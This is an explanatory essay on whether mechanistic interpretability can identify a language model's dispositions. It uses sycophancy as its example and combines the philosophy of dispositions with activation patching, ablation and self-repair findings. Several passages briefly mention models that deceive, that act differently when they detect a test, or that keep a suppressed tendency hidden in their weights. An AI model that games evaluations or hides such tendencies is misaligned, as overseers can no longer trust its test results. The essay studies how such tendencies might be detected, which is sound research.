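# What mechanistic interpretability can establish about a model's dispositions

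## What is a model disposition, and what would its mechanism be?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts and states produce its behaviour. Researchers most often study large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with behavioural interpretability, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs.

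A disposition is a standing tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Glass tends to shatter when struck, and a language model may tend to flatter its users or to cheat when a programming task is too hard. Nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet, so a developer who wants to predict its behaviour has a reason to look inside it for whatever produces the tendency. Whether today's methods can find that, and distinguish it from other things that would produce the same behaviour, depends partly on what a disposition is. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1920s, mostly using examples such as glasses and poisons, and much of the argument also applies to neural networks.

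### Trigger and manifestation

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, calls the event that sets off a disposition its trigger and the resulting behavior its manifestation. For example, salt dissolves (the manifestation) when someone drops it in water (the trigger).

Suppose a user tells a language model that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks whether that is right, and the model says yes. When another user asks for the capital without offering an opinion, the same model answers Canberra. The trigger is the user's mistaken opinion, and the manifestation is the model's agreement with it. Without the second conversation, the model might have agreed only because it didn't know the capital.

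Researchers call the wider trait sycophancy, and it is probably a cluster of dispositions. Schwitzgebel treats being hot-tempered as such a cluster, which includes responding angrily to small provocations and cooling off slowly after a fight. A sycophantic model might likewise praise a bad poem, or drop a correct answer as soon as the user objects. These tendencies may not share a mechanism, so the example is limited to the single narrow disposition.

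Dispositions also come in degrees. A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so it may agree with Sydney in sixty conversations out of a hundred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), David Manley and Ryan Wasserman hold that a thing has a disposition if it would produce the manifestation in a suitable proportion of the cases where the trigger occurs. On this analysis, one model is more sycophantic than another if it would respond sycophantically in a larger proportion of those cases. It is hard to say, though, which cases count and how much weight each should get.

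For language models, that trouble is practical. *EigenBench* (2025), a method for comparing the values that models display, scored 25 combinations of five models and five persona instructions, such as "utilitarian" or "corporate". The persona explained 79% of the variance in the scores and the underlying model 21%. *EigenBench* treats the 21% as a sign of dispositions that persist across prompts. That seems fair, but the split depends on the five personas used, and milder ones would presumably have left more of the variance to the model. A share of variance also doesn't show where in a model a tendency is located.

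### Why "if triggered, it would do it" is not enough

On the simple conditional definition, which most philosophers now think is wrong, something is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all accepted a version of this definition. Behavioural tests of language models tacitly rely on it too, since they involve supplying C and counting how often the model does M.

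C. B. Martin published the first of the standard counterexamples in 1994. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, simplified it to a live wire with a very fast circuit-breaker. The wire is disposed to electrocute anyone who touches it, but a touch trips the breaker, and the wire goes dead before it can deliver a lethal dose. The wire therefore has the disposition, even though the conditional "if someone touched it, they would be electrocuted" is false. Lewis calls a disposition finkish when its own trigger removes it. Martin's device also worked in reverse, making a dead wire live whenever someone touched it. In that case the conditional is true of a wire that lacks the disposition.

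A finkish model would need additional software that changes its weights, since an ordinary chatbot's weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed during a conversation. Suppose a company stores a model's tendency to agree in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that software can attach or detach, and a filter detaches the adapter whenever a message contains an opinion. The model has the tendency until such a message arrives, so testing it by sending opinions will never reveal the tendency.

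Masks are far more common. Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird gave the example of a fragile glass packed for shipping, which survives a blow although the glass itself hasn't changed. *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird 2004) distinguishes a fink, which removes the property underlying the disposition, from a mask (Bird's term is "antidote"), which leaves that property alone but interferes with the other conditions the process needs. An irascible man who takes a fast-acting sedative at the first insult has a finkish temper. If he keeps quiet instead, he is masking his temper. A system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation, can mask a model's disposition in the same way. If the operator tells the model there to correct factual errors, it may well correct the user about Sydney. If the operator deletes that line, the model goes back to agreeing with the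 user, even though its weights are the same.

Lewis describes an opposite case, in which a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive noise when struck, and a man who hates the noise comes and tears the dish apart. The dish ends up broken, but hardly because it was fragile. Philosophers call this mimicking. Similarly, a model whose training text gave Sydney as Australia's capital would agree with a user who believed this, but it would have said Sydney whatever the user thought.

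Some philosophers defend the simple definition by specifying the trigger more precisely. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen say that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only when struck without packing. Lewis suspects that in the case of masks this is just a difference in how we describe the same facts. That may be true of glasses, but the choice matters for models. An operator's instructions can mask a model's disposition as packing masks a glass's, and the same model can be run without them. An operator may truthfully report that its chatbot corrects mistakes, while somebody who runs the same weights without those instructions finds that the model flatters them.

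That is a reason to side with Lewis on another point, that dispositions are intrinsic: exact duplicates, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. His example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist whom it is nonetheless dangerous to annoy, because Willie has a very big brother. The dangerous disposition belongs to the brother. By the same reasoning, if a model agrees with everybody only because its system prompt demands it, the tendency belongs to the model and prompt together and an examination of the weights alone should not be expected to turn it up. (The principle has its critics. A key can lose its disposition to open a certain door because someone changes the lock.)

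What masks a model's disposition may be inside the model, as if a glass's protective packing were part of the glass. Developers often train an unwanted behaviour away, and the training may build a suppressor into the same weights that still contain the original tendency. Handfield and Bird's *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, which discusses people who follow rules imperfectly, denies that someone has a straightforward but masked disposition when the interfering dispositions are themselves fairly permanent and intrinsic to that person. Lewis is more permissive. On his account, an object can have two opposite dispositions at once if one of them is finkish, so a glass could be fragile because of one property even if another property would remove the first before the glass could break. The dispute is still open, but it is worth finding out whether the structure that produced the agreement is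 still in the model's weights and would work again if the suppressor were removed. A retrained model that has lost this structure can give the same answers on every test so far as one that still has it but suppresses it.

Lewis's own revision of the definition allows for such facts. Simplified a little, a thing is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if s occurred and the thing kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause r. This handles the circuit-breaker. Critics have replied that it doesn't handle the packed glass, which keeps all its molecular structure and still does not break. Friend's *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions* has since proposed an analysis meant to cover masks and mimics as well, using equations that give each variable as a function of its causes. A neural network is already a set of equations of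 that kind. Still, Lewis's version is more useful here because B is what interpretability researchers are looking for.

### The causal basis

Lewis calls B the causal basis of the disposition. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson had already argued in *Three theses about dispositions* (1982) that every disposition must have a causal basis. They defined it as the property, or complex of properties, that together with the trigger is causally sufficient for the manifestation, or for the relevant probability of the manifestation if the disposition works by chance.

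Their argument supposes a deterministic world in which somebody knocks an object. If the object does not break, it was not fragile. If it breaks, some earlier condition was sufficient to cause the breaking. The knock alone was not sufficient, since the same knock leaves a steel bar in one piece. Part of the condition must therefore lie in the object, and that part is the basis of its fragility.

The weak step is "if it does not break, it was not fragile", which repeats the simple conditional definition and so has the same counterexamples, finks and masks. Lewis noticed this but thought it did little harm, because fragile things usually do break when struck, so usually something must make them break. Others argue that some dispositions are bare, meaning that no other property underlies them. Their best candidates are the charge and spin of particles that have no parts.

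Unlike such a particle, a language model has billions of parts. Its output is computed by arithmetic, so the same weights and the same text give the same scores for every possible next word, apart from rounding. Chance comes in only when software draws a word according to those scores. If two models of the same design receive identical text about Sydney and reliably answer differently, the cause is a difference in their weights. A model's disposition therefore has a causal basis, but this claim is nearly trivial, because the complete set of weights will always serve as one. Interpretability papers tend to claim much more, for instance that some small, describable part of the network is the basis. The 1982 argument does not support that stronger claim, and whether a disposition needs any one particular mechanism is a separate, empirical question.

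Lewis also requires the basis to be a complete cause as far as the object's own properties go. A glass might have only half of what it takes to be fragile and acquire the other half when struck. The half it already had would be a cause of the breaking, but the glass was not fragile before it was struck. Similarly, a researcher who removes one component of a network and sees the model agree less often has found part of a cause, and the rest of the basis may be anywhere in the network.

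The mechanism may also be different in the next model. Some things are fragile because their atomic structure is irregular, others because the bonds between their molecules are weak. Poisons work in even more varied ways, and Bird uses them to show why a definition can't deal with masks simply by excluding them all. If a poison is defined as something that kills when no antidote to any poison is present, the definition can't explain why a man who has taken dimercaprol, which counters arsenic but not cobra venom, still dies of a cobra bite, because an antidote was present. Likewise, an instruction that stops a model from deferring to users may not affect a different process that also leads it to say "yes".

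From this variety Prior and colleagues concluded that a disposition is distinct from its basis. On their view, fragility is the property of having some basis that makes a thing break easily. David Armstrong identified the disposition with its basis, and Lewis declined to choose, although he said that if forced he would side with Prior. On either view, we have no reason to expect every sycophantic model to share the same sycophancy part, and the label alone explains little. Molière has a philosopher explain that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", and "the model agreed because it is sycophantic" is not much better until somebody identifies what in the model caused it to agree.

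### Where the basis would be in a network

Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active now, from dispositional ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that in a neural network, the activations (the numbers computed afresh for each input) encode occurrent attitudes and the weights encode dispositional ones. He is writing about beliefs and desires, but his point extends naturally to behavioural tendencies. The standing basis of the agreement is in the weights, and when a user brings up Sydney, the activations are the process by which that basis and the trigger produce a "yes". However, the network also uses activations from earlier in the text, so an instruction at the top can set up a tendency that lasts for the whole conversation without any change to the weights.

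Most experiments work on activations, and to follow them one needs some anatomy. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two main parts. Its attention heads carry information between positions in the text, so that the vector at the end of the question can take up something from the word "Sydney" earlier on. Its MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its result to it, and the running total at a position is known as the residual stream:

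new state = old state + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

(In most designs the MLP layer reads the total after the heads have added theirs.) Later components see earlier ones mainly through this sum.

Researchers often look for directions in the residual stream. A direction is a fixed pattern across the numbers in the vector, and a state can contain more or less of it. Many think directions correspond to units of meaning, called features. For example, one direction might represent that the user has voiced an opinion. A circuit is a subset of heads, MLP layers and connections that researchers think carries out some behaviour.

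At the last position the network converts the final state into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a likelier token, and the gap between two logits fixes the odds between them. For the running example the natural measure is the logit difference between "Yes" and "No":

logit(Yes) − logit(No) = ln [ P(Yes) / P(No) ]

A difference of 0 means "Yes" and "No" are equally likely. At 2, "Yes" is about 7.4 times as likely as "No". The difference is a finer measure than the answer itself, since an experiment can move it from 4 to 1 while "Yes" remains the more likely word.

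Four techniques recur in the research. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property, such as whether the user is mistaken, from the model's activations. Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run with its value from another run and measures the change in the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. Steering adds a chosen vector to the model's internal state, or subtracts it, to shift the model's behaviour in a particular direction.

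### Two routes around a proposed mechanism

Suppose a researcher proposes a mechanism for the Sydney case in which one attention head copies the user's favoured answer to the end of the question, and an MLP layer there uses the copy to make "Yes" more likely. The behaviour might still arise through a route that avoids this mechanism. Any such route is called a bypassing pathway, and it matters a great deal who created it.

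The model itself may have another route to agreement. Questions that end in "am I right?" probably get a "yes" more often than not in ordinary text, and a model could have learned a shortcut that responds to this surface cue whatever opinion comes before it. If the shortcut works alongside the proposed mechanism, the researcher can ablate the head thought to be responsible and find that the model agrees nearly as often as before. Another route may become active only after the ablation. Lewis imagined a similar case, in which a glass, on being struck, would lose one basis for fragility and immediately gain another. The glass would break, but not through the fragility it had before it was struck.

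Whether a model that agrees by the shortcut has the disposition or only mimics it depends on how the disposition is defined. Lewis compares a styrofoam dish with a virus. The dish that the noise-hater destroys is not clearly fragile, because the concept of fragility seems to include a standard way of breaking. But people readily call HIV lethal, although it kills mostly by letting other infections in. "Disposed to agree with users' mistakes" can be read either way. If it covers agreement by any means, the shortcut is one more basis for the same disposition. If it means deference to what the user thinks, the shortcut is a mimic. A claim to have found the mechanism of sycophancy is incomplete without specifying which definition is meant, and researchers can disagree about the same network simply because they use different ones.

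The other kind of bypassing pathway comes from the experiment itself. Suppose a researcher records the head's output while a user is insisting on Sydney, and patches it into a run where the user offered no opinion. The rest of the network now receives a mixture of states that ordinary text might never produce. A later component whose output is constant on all normal inputs may react to this mixture and raise the logit for "Yes". The researcher would be correct that the patch changed the output, but the model does not use that route when real users write to it. Similarly, Martin's device made the dead wire live when someone touched it to test it.

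If a model has another route to the behaviour that the researcher has missed, ablation makes the proposed mechanism look less important than it is, and removing that mechanism will not stop the behaviour. An experiment can also open a route that the model does not normally use, which makes the proposed mechanism look more important than it is or makes an idle component appear responsible.

### What outputs leave open

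All these experiments can mislead, but Zare (2026) argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that behaviour is also inconclusive, because outputs from a sample of conditions do not single out the disposition behind them. According to Zare, the same compliant answer could come from a stable representation of the relevant value, a rule of thumb tied to signs of an evaluation, a circuit for refusing requests, a shortcut to reward, or a deceptive strategy.

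The Sydney answer also has several possible causes. The model may be deferring to the user, reacting to the phrase "am I right?", mistaken about the geography, or following a system prompt that told it to be agreeable. Further questions can narrow these down. Asking for the capital with no opinion attached tests for ignorance, and putting "am I right?" after a claim that nobody in the conversation holds tests for the influence of the phrase. Such behavioural tests take little effort, and internal evidence can't make up for skipping them. But each question excludes only causes that the testers thought of and that would produce different answers to it. Two causes that produce the same answers to every question tried can still produce different behaviour later. For example, a model that defers to users and one that has learned to answer "yes" whenever it detects a test would get the same score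 on the same evaluation, but only the first would go on agreeing with mistaken users afterwards.

Failure to manifest a disposition is also ambiguous. Schwitzgebel points out that people routinely excuse such failures. If speaking would set off a bomb, for example, a man's silence is no evidence that he doubts there is beer in his fridge. Similarly, a model that fails to agree about Sydney may have misread a clumsily worded question or been instructed to be strict, and neither shows that the tendency is absent. Schwitzgebel doubts that any general rule can separate excused failures from real ones.

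Zare's remedy is to compare systems that behave the same way for different reasons, for instance one because of its training and another because of a prompt. The proposed experiment temporarily perturbs the internal states of both and checks whether they recover. If both recover identically, the test has failed to distinguish them. The same check applies to any internal method. For example, researchers could compare a model that training has made deferential with one that says "yes" only because its prompt tells it to, choosing models that agree with mistaken users equally often. If a method identifies the same mechanism in both, it has not yet distinguished the disposition from prompted imitation.

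## What does activation patching measure, and what does it miss?

Activation patching is the standard way to test whether part of a network contributes to a behaviour. It can distinguish two causes of the same answer if they act through different parts of the network. But when a model can produce the behaviour through several pathways, patching one component at a time can make an important component appear to contribute nothing.

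### One experiment, step by step

The experiment needs two almost identical prompts that produce different answers. In the Sydney case, these could be "I believe the capital of Australia is Sydney. Is it?" and "I doubt the capital of Australia is Sydney. Is it?" Researchers call the prompt that triggers the behaviour "clean" and the other "corrupted", even if nothing is wrong with it. The prompts should have the same number of tokens so that each position in one matches a position in the other.

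Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's output with the saved value from the clean run.

The usual readout is the logit difference, here between "Yes" and "No". Suppose it is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. Then:

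recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.5

A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the full preference for "Yes". Researchers usually repeat the third run for every head or layer to map where patches matter.

Recoveries from patching different components don't have to add up to 1, so a recovery of 0.5 doesn't mean that a head accounts for half the effect. In the clean run, a component in a late layer receives clean input from everything before it. If it passes on information from an earlier head, patching either one may restore the answer, and the same information then counts toward both recoveries.

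The map also covers only the difference between the two prompts, so it leaves out any part of the causal basis that does the same thing on both. The weights are the same in all three runs, so a patch can't identify the causal basis directly. It shows which activations carry the trigger's effect, and the researcher still has to work out which weights write and read them.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

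Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the procedure above denoising. It tests whether a clean state is sufficient to restore the behaviour in a corrupted run. The reverse procedure, which they call noising, copies a corrupted state into a clean run to test whether the original state was necessary to maintain the behaviour. The two procedures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network.

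Suppose two heads, A and B, both react to the user's belief. The results depend on how the rest of the network combines them:

| Intervention | "Yes" needs both heads | Either head is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Restore one head in the corrupted run | No change | "Yes" returns |
| Corrupt one head in the clean run | "Yes" disappears | No change |
| Corrupt both heads in the clean run | "Yes" disappears | "Yes" disappears |

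The right-hand column shows a disposition with two routes. A researcher who only tries to break the behaviour, one head at a time, will conclude that neither head matters, while one who only tries to restore it will find that head A works and may conclude that A is the mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against the second conclusion because a successful patch identifies a sufficient "control handle", and other components may be equally sufficient. The paper recommends testing in both directions as a practical step, but this still leaves out the bottom row of the table.

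"Sufficient" is also relative to the corrupted prompt. Everything the two prompts share is still in place when the patch succeeds, including the question and the word "Sydney".

*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) used patching in both directions to study something close to a disposition. The researchers wrote 45 sets of short Python functions in which a comment or name either matched the code or contradicted it, and asked four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters what the code would output. The models frequently followed the misleading comment or name. Patching traced the conflict from the changed words in early layers, through a few intermediate tokens, to the end of the prompt in late layers. Because the researchers patched the whole residual stream, to which every earlier component contributes, their results show where the information is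 but not which heads put it there or by how many routes.

### A circuit in GPT-2 small

Researchers need finer tools to identify individual heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the best-known example of their use, studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

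This tendency is harmless, but it has a clear trigger and manifestation, and the method for tracing a worse one would be the same. Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output. An ordinary patch to a head affects every later component that reads from it, so it can't distinguish a head that writes the answer itself from one that only influences other heads. Path patching sends the replaced output only to a chosen receiver and leaves the other heads' inputs unchanged. The replacement values came from sentences with three unrelated names, none repeated.

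They first looked for heads that act directly on the logits, then for heads that act on those heads, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads and works roughly like this:

- Duplicate Token Heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has already occurred and record where.
- S-Inhibition Heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that later heads pay to "John" (S stands for the subject).
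- Name Mover Heads, now attending mostly to "Mary", copy that name to the output.

A few other heads detect the repetition in a second way. Two Negative Name Mover Heads make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues could only guess why, suggesting that these heads may keep the model from being overconfident.

When a disposition depends on several routes through a model, path patching can test each one separately. In the Sydney case, a researcher could test whether the user's opinion reaches the output through the proposed copying head or by another route. But the researcher has to choose the sender and the receiver, and a large model has an enormous number of possible pairs.

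The analysis did predict a weakness. If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" into the story, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, against 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing about the circuit.

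### How the set-up changes the answer

Wang and colleagues' results depend on their choice of replacement sentences. Zhang and Nanda tested this by patching the same circuit with different corrupted prompts. When they changed only the second "John", they missed most of the three Name Movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary", they found all three with almost every technique. Patching can only trace information that differs between the original and corrupted prompts, and each corruption changes different information.

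Zhang and Nanda also compared two methods of corruption. One replaces a key word with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", and the other adds random noise to the vectors that represent the word. Factual recall in GPT-2 XL seemed to be concentrated around layer 16 when they used noise, but that peak largely disappeared when they swapped words. The noise may have disrupted the mechanism they were trying to test. On normal IOI sentences the Name Movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name, but on noised sentences they divided it almost evenly between the two names. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words wherever possible.

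A disposition with several routes therefore needs a separate contrast for each route. Changing "believe" to "doubt" can reveal deference to the user's opinion, but not a shortcut that responds to the question at the end, because both prompts contain that question.

The recovery also depends on the metric. In the worked example, the logit difference gave a recovery of 0.5. If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers, the same three runs give "Yes" probabilities of 0.95, 0.27 and 0.73, for a recovery of about 0.68. Counting only which answer is more likely gives a recovery of 1. Using probability can also hide a component that works against the behaviour. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, corruption had already reduced the right name's probability to 0.03, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03, and they missed one of the two Negative Name Movers.

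Logit difference is the safest of these, but it can still be misleading. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch that only damages the model, so that it favours neither answer, moves the difference towards zero. In the Sydney example, the difference would go from −1 to 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.25 even though the patch restored nothing. Checking the two logits separately would reveal this.

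Ablation also requires choosing what to put in place of the removed output. Setting it to zero is simple but arbitrary, since later layers may rely on the head's usual output as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros and used the head's average output instead. They averaged over sentences with three different names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated. Similarly, if a researcher studying sycophancy averaged a head's output over messages that all contain opinions, the average would preserve the information that the user has an opinion.

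### Testing whether a circuit is complete

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit, and researchers still use them. In what follows, M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and F(S) is the average logit difference when everything outside a set of components S is ablated.

A circuit C is faithful if it performs like the model M on its own, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The gap was 0.46 and the model's score was 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

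A circuit C is complete if it and the full model M behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. For every subset K of C, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. If a model has two parallel circuits and the researcher has found only one, that circuit can be perfectly faithful but incomplete, because removing all its heads from both leaves nothing of the researcher's circuit, while the model can still do the task with the other one.

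Minimality means that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. A head passes the test if removing some set of other heads makes that head's contribution visible. All 26 heads passed, although some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Faithfulness is the weakest of these tests for a disposition. A simpler circuit, which left out the negative heads and the backup heads described below, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. On that test alone it beats the full circuit. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads exposed it as incomplete, while the full circuit did well. But when Wang and colleagues searched deliberately for the worst set to remove, they found gaps of up to 3.09 in the full circuit, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The published circuit therefore fails its strictest test. (More than one circuit may also pass the same tests.)

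A developer who wants to remove a disposition needs a complete account of the mechanisms that can produce it. A circuit that reproduces 87% of a model's sycophantic answers is a good account of one way to produce them, but it is little evidence of what the model will do once that circuit is removed.

### Redundancy and self-repair

When either of two heads is enough to produce a behavior, ablating them one at a time shows no effect. Ablating heads in combination can reveal their role, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads already make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples to test.

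Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they ablated all three Name Mover Heads at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now acted directly on the output, and they called the eight strongest of these Backup Name Mover Heads. They suspected that the backup behavior came from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random and so encourages spare capacity.

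*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found the same compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, which rules out dropout as the general explanation. The study compared each layer's direct contribution to the leading answer's logit with the change in that logit after the layer was ablated. Ablation should lower the logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, since it also disturbs everything downstream, but for most layers it lowered the logit by less. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and MLP layers that normally reduce the leading answer's logit reduced it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

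*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended this to single heads, several model families and ordinary text. It measured self-repair as the difference between the expected and actual damage from ablating a head. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, other components have made up the remaining 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

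Some self-repair occurs without a second route taking over. Before computing the logits, a transformer rescales the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this step. Another part comes from erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though nothing has replaced the head. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair comes from this kind of opposition, which was already present in the intact model.

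A small ablation effect doesn't by itself show that a disposition has a second route or that the ablated head was unimportant, so researchers have to look at what changed downstream.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) did this for the IOI circuit. Four of the eight backup heads had looked much like Name Movers, but three of those four had about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were ablated, so they seem to work in parallel with them all along. Among the other heads, one went from contributing 0.05 to 0.31 when the Name Movers were ablated, and one switched from hurting the right answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). "Backup" therefore covers several different behaviors, and only some of them involve a route that opens after an ablation.

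They also explain why the direction of patching matters so much. Restoring one Name Mover in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, the most of any head. Corrupting the same head in a clean run lowered it by just 0.294, and the head fell to twelfth place. The gap of −2.281 is an interaction, meaning that the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing:

effect of breaking = effect of restoring + interaction

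When the other components have clean input, they can nearly replace this head. Noising is the default method for ranking components (Vaidyanathan et al.), but it is poorly suited to a disposition with several routes because it gives low scores to components that have substitutes. Denoising does not solve this, because it gives very low scores to the heads that detect the repeated name, which only matter when the later heads are also working.

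Interactions between components can reverse the effect of an ablation. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact and push towards the wrong name when it is missing. Removing a sycophancy circuit could likewise cause the rest of the model to behave in ways that nobody observed before the removal.

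*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads by first removing the three Name Movers and then scoring every other head by how much its importance has grown. Ordinary single ablation ranks a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, barely better than guessing. The conditional score does so 94% of the time, but the method needs the main heads as a starting point.

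*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) followed the process in Pythia-410M by removing, one by one, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. The backup response grew with each removal, while the opposition from heads that suppress copying fell almost to zero. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to the backups did not produce the same response, so the removals must affect the backups by a less direct route.

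Researchers studying a disposition should ablate the proposed mechanism and then search for another. Any mechanism they find may also contribute to the disposition in the intact model, or it may be a response that occurs only because of the ablation. Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablated network can be in a state that no input would produce. Patching only part of a component's output raises a similar concern.

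### Attribution patching, a cheaper approximation

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, which is too slow for a first search through a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how sensitive the output is to each internal number:

estimated effect = gradient × (replacement − original)

The gradient-based estimate treats the rest of the network as linear. Suppose the readout is the square of an activation, and a patch changes the activation from 1 to 3. The readout rises from 1 to 9, a change of 8. The gradient at 1 is 2 and the activation changes by 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, half the true effect.

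Earlier work had identified several failures of attribution patching, such as positive and negative effects cancelling out, and a bias from the way attention redistributes a fixed total among positions. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces the main error to curvature in the network downstream of the patch. Previous fixes used the curvature of the patched component itself, which is almost uncorrelated with the downstream curvature. Corrections based on the component's curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

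Their remedy adds a second-order term. In the example, this term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which raises the estimate from 4 to the correct value of 8. The ratio of this term to the original estimate also indicates how large the error might be. Here the ratio is 4/4 = 1, so the error may be as large as the estimate. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, a version that applies the correction in five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

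A more accurate approximation to single patching still misses what single patching misses. If either of two heads is enough to make the model agree with its user, corrupting only one has no effect, so even a perfect estimate of that effect is zero. Measuring the interaction between the heads means corrupting both together, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components.

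### What one patch at a time leaves undetermined

Suppose patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5. Using that number to describe a whole circuit assumes that the head would still contribute 0.5 if an earlier head changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows why single patches generally can't test that assumption.

Take a head A that feeds a later head B, and summarise their outputs as numbers a and b. In the simplest case the connection is affine, meaning that b = ma + c for some constants m and c. When a researcher patches A, B recomputes, so the network stays on that line. When the researcher patches B, A keeps its original value a₀. The experiments therefore visit only two lines, and the following expression is zero on both of them:

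(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

If we add a multiple of this expression to an explanation of the circuit, the new explanation makes the same predictions about the experiments but a different prediction about what happens when both heads change together.

Kadu and colleagues calculate how much single patches leave undetermined if the explanation can be any cubic polynomial in the heads' outputs. With two heads, the polynomial has 10 free coefficients and single patches can fix only 7 dimensions, which leaves 30.0% undetermined. With five heads, it has 56 coefficients and single patches fix 16 dimensions, which leaves 71.4% undetermined. If a disposition has several routes, the undetermined share grows with each one, since every additional component can interact with all the others.

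These percentages are shares of a space of possible explanations, so they don't mean that 71.4% of circuit analyses are wrong. They also apply only to idealised affine connections. If the connection is a normalisation step, only terms of degree five or higher can go undetected, and if it is a softmax, no polynomial term can.

In trained models, single patches gave some evidence about interactions, but it was weak. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Single patches could in principle distinguish all the cubic explanations they considered, but in 171 runs the interaction that the connection predicted was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both places at once. They chose this analysis after inspecting the data, and it measures how detectable an interaction would be if the model had one.

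To measure an interaction directly, they use four readouts. Write Y(u, v) for the readout when A has the replacement output u and B has v, with 0 meaning that the head keeps its clean output:

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

T is zero when B's effect doesn't depend on A, but it is far from zero when the two heads are redundant. For example, if the logit difference is 3 with both heads intact, 3 with either one ablated, and −1 with both ablated, then T = −1 − 3 − 3 + 3 = −4. This is the entire drop from ablating both heads, none of which appears when only one is ablated.

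Kadu and colleagues ran this test on the IOI circuit, with an S-Inhibition Head as A and a Name Mover as B. In the median run, changing the S-Inhibition Head altered the Name Mover's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size, although the largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small effect in all eight sentence templates. Kadu and colleagues still call the result exploratory because numerical noise prevented the planned comparison with control heads.

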